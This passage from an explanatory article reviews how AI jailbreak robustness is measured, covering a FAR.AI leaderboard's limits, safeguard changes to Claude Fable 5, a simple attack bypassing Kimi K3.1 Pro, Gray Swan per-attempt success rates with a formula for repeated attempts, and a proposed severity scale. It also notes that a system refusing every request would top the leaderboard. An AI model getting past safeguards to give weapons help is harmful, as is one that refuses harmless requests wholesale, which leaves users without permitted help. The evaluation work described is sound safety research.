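A jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. In biology, where the scoring missed about 33% of successes, a jailbreak that worked every time would typically score only 67%. The errors were evidently not spread evenly, because otherwise so many combinations could not have passed on Grok 4.5. But Grok's zero in biology may partly reflect scoring errors. Such errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because attacks on two of their predecessors rarely succeeded in preliminary tests.

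A bigger limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust a prompt in response to the target system, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Attacks of this kind did very well against the moderation service in Xin and colleagues' smaller test. The leaderboard therefore shows only that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted common, ready-made jailbreaks, a minimum standard that the other two did not meet.

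The team also did not check whether the harmful replies were correct. They cite recent research finding that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken, although Cunningham and colleagues had measured large losses in Claude Opus 4 with two methods that heavily disguise the request.

The leaderboard also doesn't count false alarms, so a system that refused every request would come first. This matters for Claude Fable 5, whose filters changed before and after the test. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model had returned with a new classifier, which blocked one jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology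 conversations it blocked by about 85% to avoid false alarms, while keeping its restrictions on areas such as virology. The July result therefore applies to stricter filters than customers had a month later.

### Results since July

F5, which sells security products, published a ranking that broadly matches FAR.AI's. In its *AI Insights August 2026*, Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

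FAR.AI's later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, shows that a high refusal rate on plain requests can be misleading. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% under one simple attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

OpenAI and Google have released new models since the July test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The results below are from November 2026.

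| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt need not be a universal jailbreak. They can also make a system seem safer than it is against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance r of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

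1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the success rates for chemical weapons, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Some requests may fail no matter how often an attacker tries, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner.

Gray Swan also runs public contests, in which people can adapt their attacks. In one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

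*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that combines how well a model resists common jailbreak techniques with how readily it answers harmless requests, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

The other weakness of a success rate is that it counts all successful jailbreaks as equally serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale like the one security teams use for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. For the publisher's chatbot, a short wrapper that anyone could copy to reveal the ending of every novel would rate as more serious than a long conversation that revealed only one ending.
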